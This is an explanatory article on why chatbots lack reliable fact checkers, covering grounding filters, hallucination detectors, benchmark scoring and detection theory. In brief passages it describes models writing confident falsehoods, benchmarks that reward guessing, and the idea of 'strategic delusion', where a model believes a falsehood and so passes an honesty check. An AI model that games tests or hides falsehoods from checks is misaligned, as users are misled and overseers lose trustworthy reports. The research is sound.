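# Why chatbots have no reliable fact checker, and why this is considered a safety gap

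## What would a chatbot fact checker do, and what do products have instead?

A chatbot is a program that answers questions and requests in ordinary prose. The best-known chatbots, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, each run on a large language model, a neural network that has learned from a huge amount of text how to continue a piece of writing. Most of their answers are right, but the wrong ones are written in the same confident tone, so it is hard to tell from the prose which are wrong.

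A chatbot fact checker would be a component that judges, separately from the writing of an answer, whether the answer's claims are true or supported. As of late 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google document no such component for the open-ended questions people ask their chatbots. They offer web search, source links and warnings instead. Business customers can also get filters that compare an answer with the customer's own documents. Some AI safety researchers consider the missing checker an AI safety problem as well as a defect in a consumer product.

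### How a model writes an answer

When a user sends a message, software splits it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and feeds them to the network as numbers. The network estimates the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software picks one, usually at random with likelier tokens favoured, adds it to the text and runs the network again on the result. This repeats until the software picks a token that marks the end of the reply, which takes several hundred rounds for a few paragraphs.

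Suppose the text so far reads "The capital of Australia is". The network might give "Canberra" a probability of 90 per cent and "Sydney" 6 per cent (invented figures). The loop then draws a word according to those probabilities, without looking up the capital. If it draws "Sydney", it continues from there, and the next sentence may well describe the harbour.

The probabilities come from training, which first adjusts the network's internal numbers until it predicts human-written text well. Developers then adjust them further, towards replies that human raters or automatic graders prefer. People write the correct capital of a country more often than a wrong one, so a likely continuation is often true. But this link is only statistical. It weakens where the training text is sparse or old, and it can reverse where a mistake is more common than the fact. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and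 colleagues, 2021) gives the example of GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, which would repeat the common belief that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck.

*Factuality Challenges in the Era of Large Language Models* (Augenstein, Baldwin and colleagues, 2023) identifies next-word prediction as the task all language models share, despite differences in architecture and training data, and adds that they have no inherent measure of factuality. A model generates a sentence in the same way whether it is true or false. Popular accounts sometimes overstate this. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT will always make things up*, models can produce convincing but inaccurate answers "just as easily as correct ones". That can't be right as a claim about frequency, since The Free Press Journal gives OpenAI's error rate for GPT-5, a model since superseded, as about 10 per cent.

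Newer features make the loop longer but don't add a comparison step. Many current models write out reasoning before they reply, which may include criticism of a draft answer, but the same token-by-token process produces that reasoning. With web search, the software runs a query and adds the retrieved text to the model's input, and the model then continues predicting from better material. A network may also carry some internal signal of its own mistakes, but the basic loop has no separate step that consults such a signal before a sentence is output.

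### What there is to check

The unit of checking is the *claim*, a single statement that someone can check without reading the rest of the answer. "It was released in 1997" becomes a claim only after someone replaces "it" with the film's name. Software often checks whole sentences instead, although one sentence can hold several claims. Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG* describes a tool that treats each sentence as one claim. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means fetching documents and placing them in the model's input.) In Google's example, a sentence names the company's founders correctly but dates the founding to 1975. The tool counts the entire sentence as ungrounded because the date is wrong.

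*Factuality* means that a statement agrees with the facts, while *grounding* means that it agrees with a given source, which may itself be wrong. Suppose a newspaper mistakenly reports that a bridge has closed. A chatbot that repeats this in a summary of the article makes a claim that is grounded but not factual. If the chatbot correctly adds from its training that the bridge opened in 1932, that claim is factual but ungrounded, because the article never mentions the date. Most of the commercial tools described below measure grounding, but their makers often describe the result as if it measured factuality.

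*Honesty* instead concerns whether a model's output matches what it internally represents as true. Evans and colleagues give the example of a system that mistakes a plane for a bird and outputs "It's a bird", which is honest but false. Testing for honesty therefore requires finding out what the system believes. They call a system truthful if whatever it states is true, so an examiner can test for truthfulness without knowing the system's beliefs, by checking what the object is.

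They prefer truthfulness to honesty as the standard, partly because nobody has settled what it means for an AI system to believe something. They also argue that if training rewards a false statement and punishes dishonesty, the easiest way for a system to satisfy both demands is to believe the falsehood, which would let it pass an honesty check. They call this strategic delusion. Since no system can be right about everything, they propose to forbid only "negligent falsehoods", statements that a contemporary AI system should have been able to recognise as unacceptably likely to be false. Somebody would still have to establish what is true, and they concede that every mechanism for doing so will make errors.

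*Hallucination* is the loosest word in the subject. Broadly, it covers any fluent statement by a model that is false or that nothing supports, such as a reference to a court case that no court ever heard. Companies draw the boundary in different places:

- OpenAI's *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?*, a help page for users, applies the word to responses that are not factually accurate.
- Anthropic's *Reduce hallucinations*, a guide for developers, adds text that is inconsistent with the context the model received.
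- AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses*, from Amazon's cloud business, treats any new information in a response as ungrounded, and the filter it describes blocks low-scoring responses as hallucinations.

AWS's filter could therefore count the true remark about the bridge's opening year as a hallucination, even though the remark is correct by OpenAI's definition. Comparing hallucination rates from two companies requires knowing what each one counted.

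### The problem, stated precisely

Jacob Hilton, writing as a researcher at OpenAI, defined the task in a way that let other people work on it. In a given setting, such as search-engine snippets or the output of a language model, each piece of text *x* has a context *c*, such as the question that prompted it. The problem is to define a procedure that takes in *c* and *x* and returns a number, *s*(*c*, *x*), for the factual accuracy of the text. Hilton wanted such a procedure mainly for training truthful models, with the risks from more advanced models in mind, but the definition applies to text from any source.

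One of Hilton's conditions is that people must be able to carry out the procedure. An evaluator with a browser and a limited number of hours has to be able to follow the instructions, so the definition can't appeal to the facts as an all-knowing observer would see them. Software may later imitate the evaluator, but the human procedure remains the standard for judging it.

Different people who follow the procedure should also arrive at the same score, except on a few judgment calls that no rule can remove. This is hard to achieve because chatbots often make claims like "The reform was broadly popular", and two careful evaluators with the same polls can disagree about such a claim because they interpret "broadly" differently. Politically sensitive claims involve more of these judgment calls, so it matters more whose judgment counts. Hilton suggests working on the procedure first, since most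 statements are not politically sensitive and Wikipedia's rules on verifiability show that clear procedures can earn considerable trust.

The last condition is that it should be beneficial to select texts *because* they score highly, which is a much stricter requirement than the score being right on average. Suppose a checker wrongly passes only one false answer in twenty. A model faces a question it cannot answer and writes twenty different false answers, and the system shows the user any answer that passes. If the checker's mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one false answer gets through is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. Selecting answers by score therefore favours the false answers that the checker fails to catch. Hilton expects any score to become unreliable under enough selection pressure, in line with Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good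 one when it becomes a target.

Hilton also counts the effects of people knowing about the procedure, since readers who understand and endorse it will trust the text more. That added trust is a benefit only if the scores are reliable.

A working fact checker for a product must also meet demands of speed, cost and coverage. It can't take an afternoon per answer, as a research procedure can. Google Cloud promises a result from its grounding check in under half a second, which is fast enough to run on every reply. OpenAI's *Hallucination Detection*, the documentation for a developers' checking tool, reports a median time of about 7 seconds when a GPT-4.1 model is the judge and 34 seconds with GPT-5. The slowest 5% of the GPT-5 checks took nearly nine minutes or longer. These times are for checking statements against fifteen company filings, and a checker that had to search the open web for each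 claim would probably take longer.

Checking costs more when an answer makes more claims. For a long answer with forty claims, a thorough checker would need forty searches and forty judgments. OpenAI charges extra for the file search behind its tool, and it advises developers to turn off the tool's written explanations in production to save money and time. Doing so cuts the median wait by 40 per cent on average, but the tool then gives no reason when it flags something.

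Coverage may be the hardest requirement to meet. People ask chatbots about their own contracts, that morning's events and villages with no web page, and they ask in hundreds of languages. Human fact-checking organisations cannot fill this gap. Augenstein and colleagues point out that these organisations pick up false claims that spread widely enough to attract notice, whereas chatbot conversations are private, so a wrong answer seen by only one person never reaches them.

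### Search, citations and warnings

Web search is the feature of consumer chatbots that comes closest to checking answers against outside sources. OpenAI enables it by default for all ChatGPT models and says it lets them look up current or niche information and give cited answers. A search engine matches a query against web pages. It does not compare the finished answer with those pages, and it cannot retrieve pages blocked by a paywall, a technical fault or a site's own settings. A published correction also does not guarantee a corrected answer. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking organisation, asked chatbots about fake content and false claims in circulation, and multiple models returned misinformation both before and after Full Fact had written about the claims.

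Citations tie parts of an answer to particular sources. Anthropic's *Citations* describes a version sold to developers, in which the software splits the supplied documents into sentences, the model attaches references to its statements in a standard format, and the software converts each reference into the quoted passage and its location. Anthropic says these citations are "guaranteed to contain valid pointers to the provided documents", which prevents a well-known failure, the invented quotation. The model may still choose a passage that doesn't support its statement, and no step checks whether the document is right. Some statements may also have no citation. Developers who use the feature to extract values from a document are advised to check that every value has one, because Anthropic doesn't guarantee it.

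Links in consumer chatbots come with weaker assurances. Google's *View related sources from Gemini Apps* tells users that some responses have no links, and that the links may lead to content "related to" parts of the response, which is a weaker claim than saying the content supports them. AI search engines did poorly in older tests. Augenstein and colleagues reported in 2023 that nearly half of the generated sentences had no citation and that only about three-quarters of the citations supported their sentence. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* compared eight engines in 2025 and judged all of them bad at citing news. Companies have since replaced most of those systems, so these results illustrate how citations can fail but are weaker evidence of how often they fail now.

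For a time, Google offered something closer to a fact checker. Google's *Double-check responses from Gemini Apps*, a help page from October 2024, describes a button that ran statements from a finished answer through Google Search. Microsoft's *Google Gemini*, a design case study, lists the stages users saw, including a search and an evaluation of Gemini's statements. Green highlighting marked statements for which the search had found similar content. Orange meant that it had found either differing content or nothing relevant, which have very different implications for the reader. Statements with no highlight either had too little information available to evaluate them or were not meant as factual. The check skipped code and tables, and it measured similarity to web pages, so a widespread myth could presumably be highlighted green. By October 2026, Google's help page on sources described only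 the links and no longer mentioned the button.

The remaining protection is a notice. OpenAI tells users to treat ChatGPT "as a first draft, not a final source". Anthropic's *Claude is providing incorrect or misleading responses. What’s going on?* warns against relying on Claude as a "singular source of truth" and asks users to review the sources it cites. Google's *Learn about responses from Gemini Apps* says that Gemini can present inaccurate information as factual, even about how Gemini itself works. These warnings don't check the answer against anything. They apply equally to its true and false sentences, and they leave the checking to the user, who often asked because they didn't know. Nick Turley of OpenAI said the advice to double-check would stay until the model is "provably more reliable than a human expert across all domains", The Free Press Journal reported.

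### Filters for business customers

The products closest to a fact checker are for developers who build chatbots on someone else's model. For example, a bank might supply its list of fees. When its chatbot drafts an answer, a second program estimates how well the list supports the draft, and the developer can block any answer that scores below a chosen threshold. In some of these tools, the second program is a judge model, which is a language model that grades a language model's output.

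In AWS's example, the bank's list gives 23.99 per cent as the charge for late credit card payments, but the chatbot gives that figure as the card's transaction charge. The filter should mark the answer as ungrounded, whereas a simple search for the number would find it in the source and miss the error.

Microsoft's *Groundedness detection* describes a similar filter that can also rewrite the text it flags. NVIDIA's *Hallucinations & Fact-Checking* describes a toolkit with several methods, one of which needs no documents. The filters differ in what input they use and what they leave unchecked.

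| Filter | What it compares | What it leaves unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| AWS | The answer with up to 100,000 characters of supplied text, and with the user's question | Whether the supplied text is true; answers longer than 5,000 characters |
| Microsoft | An answer or summary with the customer's sources | Whether the sources are true or current; it officially supports English only |
| Google Cloud | Each sentence with up to 200 supplied passages | Whether the passages are true; sentences that the software judges to need no check |
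| OpenAI | Factual claims with a collection of uploaded documents | Whether the documents are true; opinions and questions |
| NVIDIA, with documents | The answer with retrieved passages | Whether the passages are true; answers for which the developer has not switched the check on |
| NVIDIA, without documents | The answer with further answers from the same model, two by default | Any error that the model makes consistently |

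Product documentation can make a check against supplied passages sound like a check against the truth. Google Cloud calls the passages "facts", whatever they contain, and presents its support score as an indication of a response's "overall accuracy", though the score measures agreement with the passages. In AWS's simplest example, the source gives London as the capital of the UK and Tokyo as the capital of Japan, and the filter rejects the answer that Japan's capital is London. If the two cities were swapped in the source, a filter working as designed would accept that answer.

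Developers also choose how strict the filter is. AWS's default setting lowers the score for anything the source does not state, including reasonable inferences, while a newer setting allows for reasoning and conversation. Raising the threshold blocks more unsupported statements but also more good answers, and how often the filters make each kind of error has to be measured.

The tools also behave differently when the judge model fails. If the judge in OpenAI's tool returns garbled output, the tool records an error and reports the answer as unflagged, so an application that checks only the flag will let the answer through. If the judge in NVIDIA's document-based check hits its token limit before reaching a verdict, the answer gets a score of zero and the user never sees it.

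Microsoft's correction feature shows how a grounding filter can make an answer less accurate. When it launched, The Decoder reported Microsoft's caution that the tool improves consistency with source material but does not guarantee accuracy. One of Microsoft's own examples illustrates this, apparently by accident. A customer asks a support chatbot for the current interest rate, and the chatbot answers 5 per cent. The source document gives a rate of 4.5 per cent "as of July 2024". The filter flags the answer and rewrites it as "The interest rate is 4.5%." The rewrite omits the date, so a customer in late 2026 would see a figure more than two years old presented as current. If the rate had since risen to 5 per cent, the filter would have replaced a true answer with a false one. Microsoft tells customers to keep their sources accurate and up to date, but leaves them to check this themselves.

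## Can a model tell when its own answer is wrong?

A grounding filter needs documents, and most chatbot questions come without any. If the model's behaviour or internal activity differs between true and false answers, software could use that difference to trigger a warning without looking anything up. Researchers have tried asking the model to review its answer, sampling several answers to see whether they agree, and training a classifier on the model's internal activity. Each method catches some errors, mostly those where the model was guessing, but false statements that the model produces consistently are much harder to catch.

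### Asking the model to review its answer

The simplest method is to ask the model in a second prompt. In P(True), which Kadavath and colleagues proposed in 2022, this prompt contains the question, the model's own answer and a request to say whether that answer is true. The score is the probability that the model assigns to "True".

Reviewing an answer can help when the model does a step it skipped the first time. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), a paper mostly from OpenAI, describes asking DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". In ten tries it answered 2 or 3, but the correct answer is 1. The model receives the word as tokens such as "EEP" and "SEE", which makes the letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before replying, spelled the word letter by letter and got the right answer.

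Reasoning can't recover a fact that the network never learned. The paper also describes asking DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, its first author, and telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, the model gave three different wrong dates. The instruction already asked the model to review its own knowledge, but it guessed anyway. If a follow-up prompt asked whether one of the dates was right, the model would still be missing the same information from its training.

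There is little direct evidence on self-review. Kalai and colleagues cite earlier research in which a model's replies to such prompts helped predict its accuracy. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026), which compares 22 detection methods, reports that P(True) did little better than chance at spotting answers that the supplied sources did not support. The study used open models with at most 72 billion parameters, so its result may not apply to the models behind the leading chatbots.

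### Comparing several answers

Chatbot software picks each token partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers on different runs. A fact that appears often in the training text should come out the same way each time, while a guess should vary, as the three birthdays given for Kalai did.

SelfCheckGPT, which Manakul and colleagues published in 2023, uses this variation. It generates more answers to the same prompt, and a second model estimates how strongly they contradict the original. The version in Hussain and Kantarcioglu's comparison generates ten additional answers. NVIDIA's document-free filter works on the same principle.

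"Canberra" and "It's Canberra" differ in wording but give the same answer, so a useful measure has to compare meanings. Semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues described in 2024, puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other. In its simplest form, *p*(*c*) is the share of the samples that fall into group *c*, and the entropy is

*H* = −Σ *p*(*c*) ln *p*(*c*)

where the sum runs over all the groups. With the natural logarithm, the unit is called a nat.

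Suppose seven of ten sampled answers share one meaning, two share another, and one has a third. Then the entropy is *H* = −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or about 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80 nats. It would be 0 if all ten answers had the same meaning, and about 2.30 nats, the maximum for ten answers, if each had a different meaning.

Entropy measures only agreement, so ten identical wrong answers also score 0. All ten tries at the DEEPSEEK question were wrong, but they produced only two different answers, so their entropy cannot exceed ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. The invented example has higher entropy, even though its seven matching answers may well be right. A developer who blocked everything above 0.75 nats would block the answer that is probably right and let the wrong DEEPSEEK answers through.

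Sampling is also expensive, since ten extra answers take roughly ten times the computing work of the first.

### Reading the network's activations

As a network processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. In Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, each list has 8,192 numbers. The activations may contain a pattern that distinguishes true answers from false ones even when the wording does not.

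To look for such a pattern, researchers collect answers that people or a judge model have labelled right or wrong. They run these through the network, record the activations and fit a classifier, often called a probe, that uses them to estimate the probability of error. SAPLMA, which Azaria and Mitchell published in 2023, uses the last layer's activations at the answer's final token. Hussain and Kantarcioglu built a newer probe, DRIFT, which measures how activations change between four layers in the upper part of the network.

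Trained probes are fast. In tests, SAPLMA added about a tenth of a second per answer and DRIFT added 1.2 seconds. But someone first has to label examples of mistakes to train them, and *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that even an idealised detector needs such examples. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), a re-evaluation of detection methods, reports that probes often fail on subjects outside their training examples.

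Reading activations also requires access to the network, so OpenAI would have to run any probe on ChatGPT. A developer could use the probe's output as a training reward, but that training might make the probe less reliable.

### How good the warnings are

Researchers usually report a detector's quality as its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that it gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen right one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

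A detector with a respectable AUROC can still raise many false alarms. If the scores of right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.75 that catches 90 per cent of wrong answers would also flag about 63 per cent of right ones. A detector with an AUROC of 0.91 that catches the same share would flag about 27 per cent of right answers. If one answer in ten is wrong, nearly three-quarters of the second detector's warnings would be false alarms.

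Many published scores also turned out to be too high. Earlier studies often used ROUGE, a measure of shared wording, to decide whether an answer was right. A correct answer in a long sentence may share few words with a short reference answer, and ROUGE then marks it as wrong. For *The Illusion of Progress*, three people judged 200 answers, including many chosen because ROUGE and a judge model disagreed on them. The people found that 74 per cent of the answers the judge model marked as wrong were actually wrong, compared with 40 per cent of those ROUGE marked as wrong.

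The researchers then used the judge model to regrade existing detectors on two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. One detector relied on perplexity, which measures how improbable a model's words are according to the model's own probabilities. With Mistral on one set of questions, that detector's AUROC fell from 0.852 to 0.584. Semantic entropy held up best, with average AUROCs of 0.76 for Llama and 0.71 for Mistral.

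Even that result looks less impressive beside detectors that measured only answer length, which the researchers tried because wrong answers in the study tended to be longer. When the prompt included five example answers, the variation in length across Llama's samples gave an AUROC of 0.75, against 0.77 for semantic entropy. The study also counted refusals as hallucinations, so some of its scores may reflect how well a method detects refusals, which users can see for themselves.

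Hussain and Kantarcioglu found that in four of their six test sets, the prompt contained both the correct answer and a hallucinated one. A simple comparison of the wording, with no access to the network, reached an AUROC of 0.98 on one of these sets. A method that reads the network's activations and does well on such a set may therefore only have picked up differences in phrasing.

On the other two sets, described as freely generated answers, most methods fell to about chance. The exceptions were SAPLMA and DRIFT on HaluBench, a set of questions from several fields. Both reached about 0.91, so three years of further work had barely improved on SAPLMA. But HaluBench's labels came from an automated evaluator, so the probes may partly have learned to predict how that evaluator labels answers.

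None of the 22 methods worked on RAGTruth, where human experts had labelled the answers. All scored between 0.43 and 0.57. RAGTruth tests whether an answer is grounded in a supplied passage, and a model may add a detail missing from the passage because it learned that detail in training. Its sampled answers could then agree, and its activations might show no sign of a guess. That may be why semantic entropy did better in the other study, where models answered short questions from memory. The RAGTruth test was also small. Its final evaluation used a fifth of the 500 answers, and about 100 answers are too few to rule out a weak signal.

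### Judging an answer and generating one

Kalai and colleagues connect the errors a model makes when writing to the errors it makes when judging whether statements are valid. They divide all plausible statements into a valid set *V* and an error set *E*. In their Is-It-Valid test, half of the statements are valid ones from the training distribution, and half are errors picked at random from *E*.

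A language model can take this test without further training. It counts a statement as valid if the network gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of possible errors. For a base model, meaning one that has only learned to predict text, they prove that

err ≥ 2 · err(IIV) − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ

Here err is the probability that the model generates an error, and err(IIV) is the share of the test it gets wrong. The ratio |*V*|/|*E*| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right, as with a birthday, which has 364 wrong dates. The last term, δ, compares the total probability the model gives to statements above the threshold with the probability those statements have in the training distribution. Ordinary training pushes δ towards zero.

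An example shows where the factor of two comes from. Suppose a model with δ = 0 rejects 30 per cent of the valid statements and accepts 10 per cent of the errors, so it gets 20 per cent of the test wrong.

- The rejected valid statements make up 30 per cent of the training distribution. Since δ is zero, the model also puts 30 per cent of its own probability below the threshold. Valid statements can use up only a sliver of that, at most |*V*|/|*E*|, so errors take nearly all of it.
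- The accepted errors are 10 per cent of all errors, and each has a probability above 1/|*E*|. Together they take at least another 10 per cent.

The model therefore generates errors at least about 40 per cent of the time, twice its error rate on the test.

By the same formula, a base model that generates errors 10 per cent of the time should get at most about 5 per cent of the validity test wrong. This result does not necessarily carry over to self-checking, because the test picks its errors at random, whereas a checker has to judge the errors that the model writes. Some of those have a high probability and so pass the threshold. Like semantic entropy, the threshold can catch scattered guesses but misses mistakes that the model makes confidently.

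The mathematics also gives a minimum error rate for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong.

These proofs take the division between truth and error as given. *Innovation* (2026) points out that an earlier version, by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, defined a fact as any statement in the distribution of training documents. By that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia would hallucinate whenever it produced a statement absent from Wikipedia, even if the statement was true. The 2025 version allows any division into valid statements and errors but assumes that the training text contains no errors. Its authors expect higher error rates with real text.

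Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination is avoidable. A program that looked up answers in a fixed table and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate. Their lower bound on error rates applies to base models, and developers can train a finished chatbot to abstain.

### Why tests reward guessing

Most tests of language models favor guessing over abstaining. They typically give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. For example, guessing someone's birthday at random scores 1/365 of a point on average.

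Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used tests. Nine gave no credit for abstaining, and the tenth gave at most partial credit. If one model abstains when unsure and an otherwise identical model always guesses, the second will rank higher. They argue that developers who tune their models for such rankings end up teaching them to guess. Web search doesn't remove the incentive, because guessing still scores better whenever the search doesn't settle the question.

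"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating a confidence threshold *t* in each question and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. A correct answer earns 1 point and abstaining earns 0, so answering has a positive expected score only when the model's confidence is above *t*. For a threshold of 75 per cent, the deduction is 3 points (the paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3). A model that is 60 per cent sure should then abstain, because its expected score for answering is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6. At 80 per cent it should answer, because the expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2.

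This part of the paper argues from incentives and doesn't measure how much of any model's guessing comes from test scores. The paper also reprints two charts from OpenAI's GPT-4 report that fit the argument. On multiple-choice questions, the base model's probabilities closely matched how often it was right, but the match was worse after reinforcement learning, the later training that rewards preferred answers. So later training can weaken a signal that a checker might have used.

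### A test that penalises wrong answers

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, gives models a reason to abstain. It has 6,000 difficult short-answer questions in fields including law, health and software. The model gets no search or other tools, and the prompt tells it to answer only if it is confident. A judge model then marks each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted.

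The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones. This matches Kalai's scheme with a threshold of 50 per cent. The test's "hallucination rate" counts only the questions that the model did not get right, and gives the share of those that it answered incorrectly:

hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

*AA-Omniscience* (2025), Artificial Analysis' announcement of its benchmark, reports that all but three models gave more wrong answers than right ones at the launch in November 2025. In October 2026 the company removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores.

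On the revised test, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* ranks Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first, with 79 per cent correct and a net score of 67. The difference between those figures means that it answered about 12 per cent of the questions wrongly. That is roughly 57 per cent of the questions it didn't get right, which is its hallucination rate. Because the published scores are rounded, the true rate could be anywhere from 51 to 63 per cent. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon share the lowest rate, at 4 per cent.

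| Model | Test version | Correct | Incorrect | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 2025 | 36% | about 31% | 48% | 4.8 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 2025 | 39% | about 49% | 81% | about −10 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 2025 | 16% | about 22% | 26% | about −6 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | v1.1 | 79% | about 12% | about 57% | 67 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | v1.1 | at most about two-thirds | at most about 4% | 4% | at most 64 |

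The figures marked "about" or "at most" follow from the published scores. Gemini 4 Carbon's limits come from its hallucination rate and from the top three net scores, which all belong to Claude Fable 5.2 at different settings. The lowest of those three scores is 64.

The two rankings differ because the hallucination rate ignores every question that a model gets right, so a model that knows very little can do well by abstaining. LFM3-1.7B ranks third, at 8 per cent. Its name suggests 1.7 billion parameters, which is tiny for a language model, so it presumably abstains on most questions. A model that abstained on every question would have a hallucination rate of 0 and a net score of 0, which would have put it fourth out of 36 models at the launch. Claude Fable 5.2, by contrast, gets so many questions right that few remain on which it could abstain, and wrong answers to those may look especially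 plausible.

Which model is preferable depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. If each one deducts nine points, the penalty for a threshold of 90 per cent, Claude Fable 5.2 would score 79 − 9 × 12 = −29, worse than a model that never answered. This may somewhat understate the score it could achieve, since a prompt that announced the heavier penalty might have led it to abstain more often.

The leading net score rose from 4.8 to 67 in about a year, but the leader's hallucination rate also rose, from 48 to about 57 per cent. The question sets differ, so this is only a rough comparison. The improvement seems to come from more correct answers, and there is no sign that the leader has become better at declining questions it would get wrong. The low hallucination rates of the two Gemini 4 models show that a large developer can get a model to abstain far more reliably.

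### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

Models also make mistakes on questions that require no special knowledge. On 24 November 2026, Google DeepMind released a test of such mistakes. *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* (Kelly, 2026) presents it as a test of reliability. *Humanity’s First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes 544 prompts in groups of four closely related tasks. In one task, the model sees a picture of coffee mugs and must count those in the foreground that aren't steaming.

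The researchers gave the prompts to 18 models several times. The five best got 96 to 98 per cent right on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8 per cent when they had to be right consistently across repeated runs and related tasks. Some drop is unavoidable, because a model that is right 97 per cent of the time, with independent errors, gets four tries in a row right only about 89 per cent of the time. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first on the stricter measure, with 92.4 per cent.

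Models probably fail less often on everyday easy questions than these figures suggest, because the researchers built each group around a prompt that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong at least once in four tries.

The top five models scored 100 per cent when one success in repeated tries was enough, so many of their mistakes must vary from run to run. Sampling can expose this kind of error, but a consumer chatbot usually shows only one answer, so the user doesn't see the disagreement. Self-review looks less promising here because 73 per cent of the wrong answers across all 18 models came from visual tasks. Kelly and colleagues found that extra reasoning helped far less with these tasks than with text and symbols.

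## Is a general truth checker possible in principle?

The detectors in the previous section miss errors that a model makes consistently. Better engineering may reduce those misses, but a 2025 theorem shows that one idealised kind of detector often cannot exist. The theorem is too narrow to rule out a useful fact checker. Mathematics already has a reliable checker for proofs, and Amazon sells a checker that applies formal logic to written rules, such as those in a staff handbook. Both require someone to first state exactly what a claim means, and many claims in a chatbot's answers can't be stated that exactly.

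### The detection game

*(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, by Amin Karbasi and colleagues at Yale University, treats detection as a game. Each *language* in the game is the set of all statements that would be true in one possible world. The detector is given the list of candidate languages, *L*₁, *L*₂, *L*₃ and so on, but not which one is the true language, *K*.

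1. An adversary picks *K* from the list. It also picks a set *G*, which represents everything the chatbot can output.
2. At each step, the adversary shows the detector one statement from *K*. It can choose any order and repeat itself, but every true statement must appear eventually.
3. The detector may ask whether particular statements belong to *G*, as long as it asks finitely many questions.
4. The detector guesses whether the model hallucinates, which means that *G* contains at least one statement outside *K*.

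The detector gets no feedback on its guesses. It succeeds *in the limit* if all its guesses are right after some finite number of steps. It may be wrong a million times before that, and nothing indicates when the mistakes have stopped.

Karbasi and colleagues prove that a successful detector exists for a list of languages exactly when a learner, shown the same stream of true statements, could identify *K* in the limit. E. Mark Gold studied identification in 1967, and in 1980 Dana Angluin showed that it is possible exactly when every language on the list has a finite set of members that no smaller language on the list fully contains, where "smaller" means a proper subset of the first language.

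In one half of the proof, a detector that has identified *K* searches the model's outputs for one that isn't in *K*. The other half uses a working detector to find *K*. True statements rule out every candidate language that lacks one of them, but they can't rule out a candidate that contains all of *K* plus some falsehoods. The proof therefore also runs the detector on each candidate, treating the candidate's statements as a chatbot's outputs, and the detector eventually flags the candidates with added falsehoods. The first candidate on the list to pass both tests is *K*.

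### An example with whole numbers

In the paper's example, the "statements" are the positive whole numbers, and *L*ᵢ contains the multiples of *i*. The adversary picks *L*₂, so even numbers count as true and odd numbers as false. A chatbot that outputs the multiples of 4 doesn't hallucinate, since they are all even. One that outputs the multiples of 3 hallucinates, because some of them, such as 3 and 9, are odd.

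A detector can get both cases right by keeping track of the smallest number it has seen and treating only multiples of that number as true. If the stream opens with 10 and 6, the detector will first treat only multiples of 10 as true, then only multiples of 6, and it may wrongly flag the chatbot that outputs 4. But 2 has to appear eventually. From then on, the detector correctly treats the even numbers as the truths and only has to search the model's outputs for an odd one.

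Karbasi and colleagues mistakenly state that no detector exists for this list of languages. The list meets Angluin's condition, because no language in it that is a proper subset of the even numbers contains 2, and the same holds for every other *i*. Their own theorem therefore implies that detection is possible. The mistake is in the illustration and does not affect the proof.

A different list makes detection impossible. Suppose the true statements are either the numbers from 1 to *n*, for some *n*, or all the whole numbers, and the chatbot outputs every whole number. The adversary shows the detector 1 repeatedly. If 1 were the only truth, the chatbot would be hallucinating, so a working detector must eventually flag it. When it does, the adversary switches to 2 and repeats that until the detector flags the chatbot again, then switches to 3, and so on. Every whole number eventually appears,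 so all of them are true and the chatbot never hallucinated, yet the detector has flagged it infinitely many times. From true examples alone, the detector could not tell a false statement from a true one it had not seen yet.

### What labelled falsehoods add

The outcome changes if the adversary must present every statement, true or false, with a correct label. A detector then exists for every countable list of languages, meaning every list whose members can be numbered. Whenever a statement arrives labeled "false", the detector checks whether the chatbot can output it, and flags the chatbot if so. Any falsehood in *G* will eventually appear in the stream.

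Karbasi and colleagues take this as theoretical support for training on human feedback, and they call expert-labelled errors essential for detectors. The proof shows that false examples carry information that true ones lack. But the detector it describes is a lookup table, which catches a falsehood only after someone has labelled it. Whoever writes the labels must already know what is true, so the theorem assumes that the hard part of fact checking is already done. A practical detector has to generalise from a limited number of labels to new statements. Karbasi and colleagues leave for future work how many labels that would take and what happens when some of them are wrong.

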